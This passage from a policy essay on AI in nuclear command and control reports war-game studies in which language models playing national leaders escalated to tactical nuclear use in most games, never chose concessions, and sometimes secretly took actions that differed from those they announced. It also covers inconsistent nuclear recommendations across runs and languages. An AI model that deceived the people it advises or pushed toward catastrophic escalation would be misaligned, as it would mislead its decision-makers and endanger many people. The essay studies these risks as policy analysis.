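Some evidence suggests that training reduces automation bias. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public. This is reassuring about the officers who analyse a warning, but less so about the president, who is usually a civilian.

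Time pressure may matter more than the software. Kimball recommends that governments stop planning for prompt retaliation. A president who planned to wait until warheads had landed, and to rely on submarines that would survive, would not have to decide within 15 minutes whether to trust a warning system. This change would not require governments to define AI, but it would remove one of the main arguments for keeping land-based missiles, since a president who waited could lose them. The ICBM lobby would therefore probably oppose it.

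### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave as leaders or advisers in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced.

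At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of random accidents that Payne had built into the game.

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much lower figures by asking separate multiple-choice questions. They tested eight models on 151 crisis and arms control scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

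Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each contained about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

The study's design probably explains the rest. Payne's models competed to win over many turns, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again. A critic in War on the Rocks (2026) objected that such a study reveals little about a nuclear conflict that humans control.

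The inconsistency of the models' answers is more relevant to real advisers. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which could reflect real differences in doctrine. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the same decision in a board game whose rules made launching the winning move. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A president who received one confident answer could not tell whether another run or language would have produced a different one.

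*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a game about a non-nuclear US-Chinese naval crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

### Whether the promise restrains anyone

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep the launch decision with humans because neither would ever have considered giving it up, so the promise restrains nothing. Politicians trust their own judgment, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

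But Perimeter shows that leaders will hand over part of the decision if they fear they won't live to make it. They may also see an advantage in automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a catastrophic retaliation, but has less reason to doubt that a machine nobody can stop would launch one.

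A government that automated its threats to deter rivals would have to tell them, so they would know about the violation. A secret system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter would be much harder to detect, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warns that limits on AI are difficult to verify in general.

Military-industrial pressure has had little to do with the promise to keep launch decisions with humans so far, because hardly anyone makes money from automatic launch. Companies make money from the systems used before a launch. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for American nuclear forces includes more than $70 billion over ten years to modernise command, communications and early warning. Sierra Nevada Corporation won one of the largest contracts, worth about $13 billion, in 2024 for new airborne command posts. The contract mainly covers aircraft and communications,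 and governments disclose little about AI in these programmes. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the same year that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

AI companies may find it easier to enter the nuclear weapons field through software that the Pentagon already buys for conventional war. Programs that search for mobile missile launchers in a conventional war would also be useful in a nuclear one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that AI is already used for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and calls for independent reviews of where it could fail.

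The best explanation for why rivals could agree is that none of them strongly wanted automatic launch, as was also the case with blinding lasers. That is also a good reason to make the promise binding now, before officers' careers and towns' jobs depend on such systems. States would give up little, and a future leader who wanted a fully automatic Perimeter would have to break a treaty to get one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years.

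A binding promise that covers only the launch decision would leave out the stages where companies are selling AI. Governments could define "informing" more concretely, for example by requiring that a leader hear from at least one source that does not depend on AI, just as Petrov's superiors could check his satellite warning against ground radar. Governments could propose this at the talks on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen.
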